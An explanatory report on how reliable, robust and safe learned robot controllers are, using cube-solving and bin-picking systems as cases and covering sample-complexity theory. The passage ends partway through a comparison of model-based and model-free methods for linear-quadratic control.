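# Reliability of learned robot controllers in uncertain environments: sample complexity, variance, robustness and safety

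## Learned robot controllers and what reliability means

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. It works in a loop in which the robot measures its surroundings and joint positions, the controller computes a command, the motors carry it out, and the robot measures again because the action has changed the readings. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a paper on robot architectures, describes the loop as perceiving, planning, deciding, acting and feeding the consequence into the next decision.

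For decades engineers derived controllers from physics. To balance a pole hinged on a cart, for example, an engineer writes down the equations of motion from the masses and lengths and derives a rule such as "push with a force equal to k₁ times the pole's lean plus k₂ times the speed at which the lean grows". The rule has two adjustable numbers, k₁ and k₂, and the engineer can prove that the pole returns upright from any lean below a certain size if the real masses match those in the equations. For a learned controller, an algorithm instead uses data to adjust the weights of a neural network, often millions or billions of them, until the network's outputs produce good behaviour. Roboticists call the resulting rule a policy. It maps what the robot observes to its next action.

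Robotics is turning to learned controllers because physical models do not cover every situation a robot meets. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap for AI in robotics*, point out that engineers developed the classical methods for structured industrial settings, and that these methods work poorly outdoors and with the variety of objects in an ordinary home. Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning*, describe a field moving from model-based to data-driven methods, and *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, treats this move as already complete in state-of-the-art systems. However, a network with a billion weights usually comes with a record of trials instead of a proof like the one for the cart-pole rule. Billard and colleagues prefer combining learning with known physics and provable control methods to learning everything from scratch.

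### The Markov decision process

Much of robot learning rests on one mathematical description, the Markov decision process (MDP). Cheng (2021), in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, a Caltech doctoral thesis, writes it as a tuple (S, A, f, r, γ). For the pole on the cart the five parts are:

- **States S:** the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole.
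- **Actions A:** the forces that the motor can apply.
- **Dynamics f:** the rule that gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). The learner may not know it.
- **Reward r(s, a):** a number for each step, say 1 while the pole stays up and 0 once it has fallen.
- **Discount factor γ:** a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy π_θ(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s, and θ stands for the network's weights. One run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the task is a rollout. Learning then means finding the θ with the highest expected return:

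J(θ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E denotes an average over the rollouts the policy produces. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the same reward now. For a robot that takes 50 actions a second, those 100 steps last two seconds. If the pole never falls, the return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Because J(θ) is an average, a rare disaster may barely change it. Suppose two policies are identical except that one smashes the cart in 1 rollout out of 10,000, at a penalty of 100. Their expected returns differ by at most 0.01 on a scale of 100. No learning algorithm that estimates returns from a few hundred rollouts will detect a difference that small.

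Real robots also lack direct access to the state. For example, a mug hidden behind a cereal box is part of the kitchen's state but doesn't appear in the camera image. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) therefore writes the policy as a function of an observation, which consists of images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. Most of the models it surveys use only the current observation, so they have no record of a mug that has just gone out of view.

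### How a robot gets its policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error. The robot, or more often a simulated copy of it, carries out some rollouts and collects rewards. The algorithm estimates which small change to the weights would raise the expected return, makes that change, and repeats the process with the new policy. The update is θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α∇J(θₖ), where α sets the step size. Model-free RL learns from this experience alone. Model-based RL first fits an approximation of the dynamics f and uses it to plan or to train the policy. Cheng notes that this needs fewer trials but leaves the result exposed to errors in the model. Both kinds require someone who can write a reward that accurately measures the task, but not someone who can perform it.

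Imitation learning trains a controller to copy a demonstrator. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the recording pairs each observation with the action the person chose. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats this as a prediction problem and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, lists the advantages as no reward to design and less risky exploration. However, collecting demonstrations takes human labour. Understanding AI (2026) reported that the start-up Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to fine-tune a model for the single skill of turning a sock inside out.

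A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. The definition in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes systems in which a language model only selects from a set of ready-made skills. Developers take a network trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot demonstrations, so the method is mostly imitation learning. RT-2, the 2023 model that gave the class its name, expressed actions as text tokens. Many later models output a chunk of future actions at once. According to Kadam and Parsa, most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, one prominent model (π₀) learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, and some developers now add RL on the robot's own attempts after deployment. Developers hope that knowledge from the web will carry over to objects that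 no demonstration contained, but so far it does so only in part. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) describes VLAs as generalising worse than the vision-language models they are built from, mainly because robot datasets are orders of magnitude smaller.

### Sources of uncertainty

An environment is uncertain for a robot when the robot cannot predict from its sensors and training what a command will lead to. The remedy depends on the cause of the uncertainty.

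Sensor noise is the most familiar cause. A depth camera pointed at a drinking glass returns scattered distances because much of the light passes through, and the gripper closes a centimetre short. Engineers can often reduce the effect of noise by using redundant sensors. In Cheng's example, a laser scanner and a pair of cameras each locate an obstacle with an error probability of 10⁻⁴. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 10⁻⁸. But thick fog degrades both, so their errors are not always independent.

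Even a robot with perfect sensors would face unknown physics. A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water behave differently when a gripper lifts them, which Understanding AI gives as a reason why useful handling is harder than acrobatics. One robotics executive told the outlet that for a dancing robot, "the floor doesn't do anything." Simulators do not remove this uncertainty, and Billard and colleagues single out contact forces and deformable surfaces as areas where simulated physics differs from real physics.

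Robots also encounter objects and scenes that their training data did not contain. In a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, a robot from Galbot took boxes off a shelf and put them in a chute. According to Understanding AI, Galbot had to train the robot on each new product the warehouse added.

Other people's behaviour is the hardest thing to predict. A driver who has kept to one lane for an hour may swerve into the next. Cheng treats human behaviour as a separate category because people act on intentions and respond to what the robot does. He considers it fair to assume that two sensors err independently, but not that two predictors of the same driver do, so redundancy helps less here.

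The uncertainty from each of these causes can include both randomness and ignorance. More data reduces ignorance, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, but not randomness, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if a robot pushes cartons along a table and their stopping distances have a standard deviation of 2 cm, its estimate of the average distance has a standard error of 1 cm after 4 pushes and 0.2 cm after 100. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of pushes, but individual stopping distances still vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

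The boundary between randomness and ignorance depends on what the robot measures. If the scatter comes from differences in weight, a scale under the table lets the robot know much of what would otherwise be random to it. Human behaviour involves both kinds of uncertainty. A single swerve may be unpredictable, but how often drivers swerve can be learned, and a robot's designers can be badly ignorant of it when swerves are rare.

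The distinction matters because the two call for different reactions. The robot system in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) first checks whether a situation lies within its training data. If it does not, the robot continues under a person's supervision and collects the missing data. Many other systems react to every kind of uncertainty by slowing down or acting more cautiously. *TRIAGE* (2026) criticises this because corrupted observations and a wrong model of the dynamics are different faults. Looking again helps when the camera is noisy, but not when the controller's model has the wrong weight for the carton.

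### Reliability, robustness and safety

People use these three words almost interchangeably about robots, and the properties come apart easily.

A reliable controller does its job under the expected conditions. In its framework for managing AI risks, the US standards institute NIST adopts an international definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A reliability figure is therefore incomplete unless it comes with a time interval and a description of the conditions.

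Robustness is how much of its performance a policy keeps when those conditions change, for example when the lighting is different, the floor is wetter or the box is heavier. A policy can be very reliable but hardly robust. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks fail after small changes to the scene.

Safety concerns harm. Cheng defines a system as safe if it never leaves a set of safe states chosen by the designer, such as all those in which the robot keeps its distance from people. A robot that freezes whenever it is uncertain may be safe but useless. A delivery robot that completes every trip but occasionally runs into someone is unsafe, even though it is reliable as measured by deliveries.

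Cheng also calls training unreliable, since the same algorithm can produce a working policy in one run and a useless one in the next. This kind of unreliability is a property of the learning process, whereas a customer who buys one finished robot cares about the policy inside it.

### Failure rates and the length of the task

Researchers usually report success per task, but operators care about failures per hour, because each failure may need a person to step in, and regulators care about harm per hour. Converting a rate per task to a rate per hour requires the length of the task. If a task lasts T seconds and fails with probability p, a robot that works without pause fails on average 3,600 × p / T times an hour. The table applies this conversion to a failure rate of 1% per task and a harm rate of 0.01% per task.

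| Length of one task | Tasks per hour | Average time between failures (1%) | Average time between harms (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1,800 | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 40 seconds | 90 | 67 minutes | 111 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 17 hours | 1,667 hours |

The same success rate can thus describe both a robot that needs help every few minutes and one that needs it less than once a working day. The 40-second row matches the pace of the Galbot robot that Understanding AI saw. Galbot told the outlet that newer deployments run twice as fast. If the failure rate per box stays the same, doubling the speed doubles the failures per hour. Success rates can also leave out how long a task takes. On a set of household tasks, the Physical Intelligence robots succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them.

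A robot's failure rate also doesn't determine its harm rate, because most dropped boxes hurt nobody, and a robot can injure someone during a task it goes on to complete.

Cheng measures safety per planning period, the short time for which a robot commits to a plan before planning again. He sets this period at two seconds and defines the safety threshold δ as the accepted probability of a safety violation within it. A δ of 10⁻⁶ allows a violation about every three weeks of continuous operation. Cheng estimates from US road statistics that human drivers achieve 10⁻⁸ or better, equivalent to one violation in more than six years of continuous driving.

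At the start of his thesis, Cheng writes that in most applications, a robot that fails 1% of the time will frustrate its users, and one that causes harm 0.01% of the time will not be acceptable. He does not say whether these are percentages of tasks, planning periods or something else. If the unit is a ten-minute task, the harm limit is one injury in 1,667 hours. If it is a two-second planning period, the limit is one in under six hours, which is 300 times as often. The thresholds are useful for showing that harm needs a far stricter limit than failure, but they need a unit before anyone can test a robot against them.

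Cheng grants that learned controllers had achieved impressive results in well-defined settings, such as solving a Rubik's cube and sorting objects from a bin, but holds that they could not yet work in highly uncertain environments, such as a crowded street, because of significant problems with the reliability of learning, robustness and safety. He traces much of the trouble to treating the policy as a black box, and argues that learning has to use some prior knowledge of the robot or its surroundings. Cheng defended the thesis in December 2020, more than two years before RT-2, and the rest of this report is about how far his claim still holds in 2026.

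## Why cube solving and bin picking worked

Cheng's two examples of success, solving a Rubik's cube and sorting a bin, are laboratory tasks. The best-known systems for both date from 2018 and 2019, and their published tests are detailed enough to show how well the controllers did and how much the surroundings made the tasks easier.

### OpenAI's cube-solving hand

In October 2019 the AI company OpenAI presented a five-fingered robot hand that could solve a scrambled Rubik's cube. The system divided the work between a conventional planner and two neural networks (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*).

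The planner is the Kociemba solver, ordinary puzzle software that computes a sequence of face turns to solve the cube. The team converted this sequence into rotations, which turn the top face by 90 degrees, and flips, which tip the whole cube so that a different face is on top. Because the solver had worked out the solution, the learned parts only had to carry out the next step without dropping the cube.

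A vision network estimated the cube's orientation and position from three cameras around the hand, with errors of about 8 degrees and 6 millimetres on real images. The angle of each face was harder to see because the fingers and palm hid much of the cube, so in most experiments the team used a cube with built-in sensors that sent its face angles over Bluetooth. A motion-capture system tracked lights on the five fingertips.

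The control policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next. Its inputs are the fingertip positions, the estimated state of the cube and the next step. It outputs a movement for each of 20 joints 12.5 times a second. The reward in training was 5 for each completed step and −20 for a dropped cube, plus a term for progress toward the goal.

Both networks learned entirely in simulation. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, using 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

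### Automatic domain randomization

A simulated cube never behaves exactly like a real one, and Akkaya and colleagues made no attempt to match the cube's physics precisely. They relied on domain randomization, which means varying a simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy copes with the real robot. In OpenAI's earlier work, engineers had spent months choosing the ranges of friction, mass and so on by hand. The 2019 system used an algorithm, automatic domain randomization (ADR), that sets the ranges itself:

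1. Start every parameter at a single value, measured on the real robot where possible.
2. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw all the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
3. Run the policy in this simulation and record how many steps it completes.
4. After enough runs at that end of the range, average the results. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outward by a fixed amount. If it is below a low threshold, move the end inward.
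5. Repeat, while the policy continues to train on simulations drawn from the current ranges.

If the range for the cube's width is 55 to 59 mm and the algorithm picks the upper end, it runs the policy on 59 mm cubes with random friction and mass. If the policy does well, the range widens to 55 to 60 mm, and if it does badly, the range narrows to 55 to 58 mm. Training therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end, the simulated cubes were 49 to 66 mm wide and weighed 36 to 158 grams, and gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

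The training ranges included conditions no real hand will meet, such as gravity of 14. Akkaya and colleagues argue that such wide ranges help because a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for each simulated world, so it must learn to identify the one it is in. Their measurements fit this explanation. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. The team could also predict from the network's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with accuracy rising from chance level at the start to over 80% after a few seconds of handling.

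The clearest evidence for ADR comes from an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target orientations. The team trained two policies for the same time with the same settings, one on manually chosen ranges and one with ADR. In simulation, the manual policy averaged 42.5 successful turns out of a possible 50 and the ADR policy averaged 40.5. Over ten trials each on the real hand, the manual policy averaged 2.7 and the ADR policy 13.3. A good score in simulation was therefore a very poor predictor of how a policy would do on the robot.

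### How often the hand succeeded

For the cube, the team ran ten real trials per policy, all with the same scramble of 26 rotations and 17 flips. The hand started each trial with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as difficult for the hand as solving a scrambled cube and easier to set up. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step.

| Policy | Source of face angles | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
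|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks of training | Sensor cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks of training | Sensor cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months of training at larger scale | Sensor cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy as the row above | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The best policy solved a full scramble in 20% of trials, and the success rate without the sensor cube was zero. Two successes in ten trials are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 56%. The test was also hard, since it required 26 quarter-turns, the most needed to solve any cube.

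The team then disturbed the real hand in ways the simulator had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several rotations and flips in each case, but the team did not count successes, so these tests show some robustness but not how much. In simulation, disabling a random joint partway through a trial sharply raised the failure rate. The rate then fell as the policy adjusted, but it stayed above that of an intact hand.

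A robot can have a 20% success rate on a long task even when its individual movements are reliable. If every step had the same independent chance of success, finishing all 43 steps 20% of the time would require a 96.3% success rate per step. The best grasping systems of the time had about the same success rate for a single grasp, but they looked far more reliable, mainly because a failed grasp doesn't end the job.

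### Learning to grasp from real and artificial trials

Google's QT-Opt system (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) learned from grasp attempts by real robots. It used seven arms, each with a two-finger gripper, a bin of objects and one over-the-shoulder camera. Over four months, the arms made 580,000 grasp attempts on about 1,000 different objects. They then made another 28,000 attempts with the latest policy.

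QT-Opt trains a network, called a Q-function, that takes the camera image and a possible movement and estimates how likely the attempt is to end with an object in the gripper. To choose a movement, the software scores 64 random candidates, keeps the best six, draws 64 new candidates similar to those, and scores again. It repeats this search for each movement, and an attempt can include up to 20 movements. Because the robot uses a new camera image for each movement, it can follow a ball that rolls away or let go of a slipping object and grip it better.

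The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of an attempt, minus a small penalty for each movement. The robot checked the result by dropping the object back and comparing camera images, so nobody had to label the 580,000 attempts by hand.

On objects absent from the training data, QT-Opt succeeded in 96% of attempts. Seven robots made 102 attempts each, 714 in all, so this figure is far more precise than the cube results. The robots put each object back after lifting it. In another test, repeated five times, they had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects. Success was 88% over the first 20 attempts and 76% over all 30, and they emptied the bin in two of the five runs. The last objects were usually small and stuck in corners that the gripper could not reach, so part of the difference comes from difficult objects staying in the bin longer.

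*Dex-Net*, a research project at UC Berkeley's AUTOLAB, used calculation instead of real practice. *Learning ambidextrous robot grasping policies* (Mahler, Matl and colleagues, 2019) describes version 4.0, in which a simulator dropped random selections from 1,664 digital objects into heaps. For each candidate grasp, a program used the equations of contact and friction to compute the probability that the grip would hold against gravity and a random push, and labelled the grasp good if that probability was above one half. The simulator also varied friction, the objects' mass and the camera's position within ranges that the team had fixed in advance.

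The team used 5 million such examples to train one network for a two-finger gripper and one for a suction cup. Each network estimates the probability that a grasp will succeed, and the robot carries out the grasp with the highest estimate. The networks use depth images, which record distance instead of colour. *Learning Ambidextrous Robot Grasping Policies* explains that artificial depth images closely resemble real ones because a simulator can compute them accurately and an object's colour does not affect them.

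The real tests used 75 unfamiliar objects in three levels of difficulty. On the middle level, household objects such as toys and tools, the robot succeeded in 125 of 131 attempts, or 95%. It made about 300 successful picks an hour, so at that success rate roughly 16 attempts an hour would fail, or one every four minutes. The robot was considerably less reliable on the hardest level, which included deformable objects, a porous toy that the suction cup could not hold and finely detailed printed parts.

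### Why a failed grasp can be retried

When a gripper misses, the object usually stays in the bin. The robot loses a few seconds, takes a new picture and tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.95, this is 99.75% after two attempts and 99.99% after three.

Repeated attempts at the same object are not independent. Suppose a gripper cannot pick up 4% of objects and misses the others 1% of the time. Its first attempt succeeds about 95% of the time, but a second attempt after a failure succeeds only about 19% of the time, because most of the objects it failed on are ones it cannot pick up.

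Sanders, Danielczuk and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking*, studied an even simpler cause of repeated failure. If a missed grasp leaves the bin unchanged, the camera takes the same picture and the policy chooses the same grasp again. They gave the robot a memory of its failed grasps so that it would try a different one. In 50 heaps made from 12 objects prone to this problem, the best version more than doubled successful picks per hour compared with a Dex-Net policy without memory. Retrying works when the failure does no damage and the next attempt is different.

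### What followed by 2026

Seven years after the robot hand, a four-legged robot solved a cube with its front feet. The cube in *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (Amiet, Sánchez-Blanco Repgen and colleagues, 2026) was 40 cm wide, weighed 4.6 kg and stood on the floor. The system divides the work much as OpenAI's did. The robot walks around the cube to read its colours, the Kociemba solver plans the turns, and policies trained in simulation with RL flip the cube and turn its layers. The system needs no sensor cube or motion capture, because all its cameras are on board.

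The real robot completed all three solves the team attempted without human help, each in about 30 steps and eight to nine minutes. In separate tests on the robot, both kinds of flip succeeded in 15 of 15 trials, counterclockwise rotations in 13 of 15 and clockwise rotations in 10 of 15. The paper's higher figures, 97.4% to 99.8% for the policies that ran on the robot and their training versions, come from simulation.

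The robot finished all three solves, although it failed a third of its clockwise rotations. Almost all the failed rotations had turned the layer too far, and during the solves, the landing after the next flip usually pushed slightly crooked layers back into line. The cube also sat on the floor, so the robot could not drop it. The solves were shorter than OpenAI's 43-step test, which suggests that the cubes were less thoroughly scrambled. Three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 30%.

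Bin picking went from the laboratory to industry. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2 million picks in Amazon test cells built to resemble the company's working package robots. An arm with eight suction cups lifts packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and places them on mobile robots. In the comparison system, conventional software proposed picks and a learned model ranked them. The new version added three small models, trained on variations of only 1,000 real picks, that adjust the position and rotation of each proposed pick.

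With a million picks per version, the rate of missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. Chance would shift either rate by only about 0.03 percentage points, so the improvement is real. The share of picks that lifted more than one package rose from 0.84% to 0.89%. The robot can try again after most misses, but a package that falls beside the belt may block the cell until a person removes it.

Loose products are harder to pick than packages. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on records from working Amazon robots, with about 11 successes for every failure. About 8% of the picks in this training set failed, though the failure rate across all robots may differ. The difficult items included plastic bags, transparent containers, round bottles and heavy boxes.

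### What made the settings well defined

These systems used different hardware and training methods, but their tasks shared several conditions. Each robot had one goal and worked in a fixed space with nobody nearby. A sensor could check the outcome, and the robot could easily try again after a failure. The variation it met was narrow enough for a simulator or a bin of objects to cover. No study removed these conditions one at a time, but several of the results above show what happens when one weakens.

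The fixed workspace mattered even inside OpenAI's laboratory. When the team reran its earlier block-turning policy after modifying the hand, its enclosure and the simulation, the average number of successful turns fell from 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because of those changes. The quadruped depends less on a fixed workspace, since it walks around its cube and can be 10 cm out of place for most of its skills. It still struggled on slippery ground, where one kind of flip pushed the cube along instead of tipping it.

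A reward is easy to write when the task has a single goal with a checkable outcome. "The gripper holds an object above this height" fits in one line of code, and a camera can verify it hundreds of thousands of times. Similarly, the sensor cube supplied the robot hand's policy with a measurement of how far each face had turned. When cameras had to supply the face angles instead, the success rate for half a scramble fell from six in ten to two in ten.

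Easy retries matter both in training and in use. In training, a simulator can easily reset a dropped cube, and QT-Opt's arms refilled their own bins by dropping the objects they had lifted. In use, the grasping robots could still retry, but the hand had only one chance at each scramble, which explains much of the gap between its 20% success rate and their 95%.

Learning from mistakes was acceptable because no people were nearby. QT-Opt began with a scripted policy that failed in 70% to 85% of its attempts, and the arms ran unattended at night and at weekends. An arm that failed that often beside a person would need a separate safety system.

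Designers randomize the simulation so that training covers the variation the robot will meet. When OpenAI trained its vision network without randomization, the error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which is useless for control. With randomization, the error on real images was 8 degrees. But randomization can't cover variation that the designers didn't think of or that the physics model can't represent.

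### The same conditions in a crowded kitchen

A household robot may have to clear up after dinner while people are still in the kitchen. The workspace changes from minute to minute as people open drawers, move chairs and put down hot pans. The robot also has several goals, some of which conflict. For example, it should clear the glasses but leave the one that somebody is still drinking from.

Some outcomes remain easy to check, such as whether a plate is in the dishwasher. But a designer cannot easily base a reward on whether leftovers are still wanted, because no height sensor or before-and-after image can show that.

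A kitchen robot can't always retry after a failure. It can pick up a dropped plastic cup and try again, but a dropped wine glass breaks and leaves shards on the floor that could hurt people. If the robot handled 40 objects per meal and failed on 8% of them, as in the Amazon item data, it would fail about three times per meal. In bin picking, three failures would usually just mean three more attempts, but in a kitchen the consequences depend on which objects were involved and who was standing nearby.

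A robot in a kitchen also faces much more variation. Kitchens normally contain the bags, bottles and transparent containers that warehouse robots have trouble with, as well as liquids, food and wet surfaces. People in the kitchen react to the robot, and a designer cannot cover their reactions by widening a range of values, as with friction or mass.

Some kitchen tasks would meet most of the conditions, such as loading plastic cups into one dishwasher rack in an empty kitchen at night. Engineers often make a task feasible by narrowing it in this way, but each restriction also removes part of what the household wanted the robot to do.

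## Why learning takes so many trials

OpenAI's cube-solving hand took about 13,000 simulated years of practice and QT-Opt used 580,000 real grasps, both for tasks far narrower than clearing up a kitchen. Theorists have derived a formula for how much practice a learner needs in the worst case. It greatly overestimates what real robots need, but it shows which features of a task increase the amount of practice required.

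### A formal definition

Sample complexity is the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a stated performance with a stated probability. One sample is one observed step: a state, an action and the state that followed. Write J* for the expected return of the best possible policy and π_N for the policy that an algorithm produces from N samples. The sample complexity is the smallest N for which

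P[ J(π_N) ≥ J* − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the acceptable error and δ is the probability that learning fails, so 1 − δ is the confidence. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training runs must end with a policy whose return is within 1 of the best. Cheng's safety threshold is also written δ but is a different quantity.

The best-understood case has a finite number of states, |S|, a finite number of actions, |A|, and a simulator that can start from any state. The most basic method tries every action in every state equally often, records which states follow, and computes the best policy for the resulting table of frequencies. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that this method needs a number of samples of the order of

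N ≈ |S||A| · log(|S||A|/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

if the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1. They also prove that no method that fixes its number of trials for each state and action in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For methods that choose each trial in the light of earlier ones, they cite a lower limit from 2020 that differs only in the logarithm.

The factor |S||A| comes from treating every pair of state and action separately in a table. If the robot learns what happens when it pushes a mug at one spot, the table entry for a spot a centimetre away doesn't change. The factor 1/ε² comes from averaging, where halving the random error takes four times as many trials. The logarithm allows for the chance that at least one of the many estimates is badly off. It grows slowly, so in the example below, lowering δ from 5% to 0.05% adds less than a fifth to the total.

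The third power of 1/(1 − γ) is harder to explain. This quantity, written H here, is roughly the number of future steps that matter and also the highest possible return. If the table is slightly wrong about where an action leads, the error affects every later step. By a crude argument, the error per step is up to H/√n after n trials of each pair. Over H steps this adds up to H²/√n, so keeping the total below ε takes H⁴/ε² trials.

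*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) reduced the number of trials needed for a task of H steps from about H⁴/ε² to H³/ε², where ε is the allowed error. The total return lies between 0 and H, so its variance can't exceed H². The variances of the H steps add up to that total, so they average at most about H per step instead of H². With n trials, the error per step is then about √(H/n) and the total error is about H^1.5/√n, which falls to ε when n reaches about H³/ε².

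### A seven-joint arm in numbers

A robot arm with seven joints has 10⁷ states if the range of each joint is divided into 10 bins. If each joint can move forward, move back or stay where it is at every step, the arm has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions, and so about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ state-action pairs. With γ = 0.99, H is 100, so an error of 1% of the highest possible return means ε = 1. The factor 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) is then one million, and the formula without its logarithm gives 2.2 × 10¹⁶ samples. A robot that takes 50 actions a second would need about 14 million years to collect them.

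Zurek and Chen's full guarantee, which includes a logarithmic factor and a constant of 37², gives an even higher number, about 9 × 10²⁰ samples for δ = 0.05. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so the smaller number is the better guide to the scale of the problem.

The number of samples remains large without discounting. Zurek and Chen also treat robots that run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward per step. In their formula for this case, the diameter D replaces the horizon, giving |S||A|D/ε² times the logarithm. D is the expected number of steps that the best policy needs between the two hardest states to connect. If each command moves a joint by one bin, D is 9. For an error of 0.01 in an average reward between 0 and 1, the arm would still need about 2 × 10¹⁵ samples.

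The example is also far too simple for useful work. If a joint turns through 300 degrees, each bin is 30 degrees wide, which is much too coarse for picking up a cup. The states also leave out the cup and the speed of each joint. Adding ten bins of speed for each joint would multiply the number of states by ten million.

Real robot arms can learn from less data than the formula gives, because the formula covers the worst-case process of a given size, in which knowing about one state does not help predict another. A real arm moves in almost the same way from two neighbouring positions, so data from one helps predict how it will move from the other.

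### What a neural network gains and gives up

A neural network exploits this similarity because all its outputs depend on the same weights. An update after a successful grasp of a red mug also changes what the network does with a blue one. QT-Opt's 580,000 attempts, with up to 20 movements each, come to at most 12 million movements. The imaginary arm would need about two billion times as many samples, even though there are far more possible camera images than arm states.

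With a table, enough samples eventually correct every entry, but a network has no such guarantee, because an update that improves the policy for mugs can make it worse for plates. Training can also stall at a policy that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. The network also produces actions in situations far from anything in its data, and no theorem limits how bad those actions can be.

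Some theorists replace the number of states with a measure of how varied the available policies are. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower limit on the number of samples that grows as C(Π)/ε² · log(1/δ). Π is the set of policies the learner chooses from, and C(Π) is roughly the number of different state-action combinations these policies can reach at a single step. In the proof, the learner is like a gambler facing C(Π) slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to try each one to find the best. A robot choosing between two ready-made policies needs few trials, even in a world with billions of states. But a large network can represent so many policies that C(Π) may be enormous. Because the result is only a lower limit, a network trained on that many samples may still fail.

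### Learning a model or learning the policy

Engineers know things about a robot that a table can't express, such as the fact that forces produce accelerations. Model-based RL can build this knowledge into the dynamics model it fits, while model-free RL doesn't fit one. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a good control problem for comparing the two. Engineers have known how to solve it for decades, so theorists can measure every learner against the best possible controller.

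In LQR, the next state is a linear function of the present state and the command, plus random noise:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

Here x lists n measurements such as positions and speeds, u lists p motor commands, w is the noise, and A and B are constant matrices. The controller has to keep the average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu low. The designer picks Q to penalise distance from the target and R to penalise effort. An engineer who knows A and B can calculate the best controller, which has the form u = Kx. The cart-pole rule with its two numbers k₁ and k₂ has this form.

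The matrices A and B together contain n(n + p) numbers. Near a fixed posture, a seven-joint arm behaves almost linearly. Each joint has a position and a speed, so n is 14, and each has one control input, so p is 7. The learner therefore has 294 numbers to find. Each observed step supplies 14 equations, so 21 well-chosen steps would be enough if there were no noise.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, worked out what noise adds. Their method sends random commands to the system in N short rollouts and fits A and B to the results. It then estimates how wrong the fit could be and designs a controller that works for every system within that range. If N is large enough, then with probability 1 − δ the extra cost, as a fraction of the lowest possible cost, is at most of the order of

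C · √((n + p) log(1/δ) / N)

The number of rollouts therefore grows with n + p, which is 21 for the arm, rather than with the arm's ten million positions. C depends on the system, and Dean and colleagues point out that it reflects an odd trade-off. Strongly damped systems are easy to control but hard to estimate, and the reverse is true of unstable ones.

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares a fitted model with policy gradient, a widely used model-free method. Policy gradient adds random noise to the commands, compares the rollout's cost with a reference value called a baseline, and shifts K towards the commands that did better. The table gives formulas for the extra cost after N rollouts of T steps each. Its last column evaluates them at n = 14, p = 7 and T = 100, leaving out constant factors.

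| Method | Extra cost after N rollouts | Rollouts needed, relative to a fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | at most about np/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, best baseline | at least about p²n/N | 7 |
| Policy gradient, common baseline | at least about Tpn²/N | 1,400 |
| Policy gradient, hardly any baseline | at least about T²pn³/N | 2 million |

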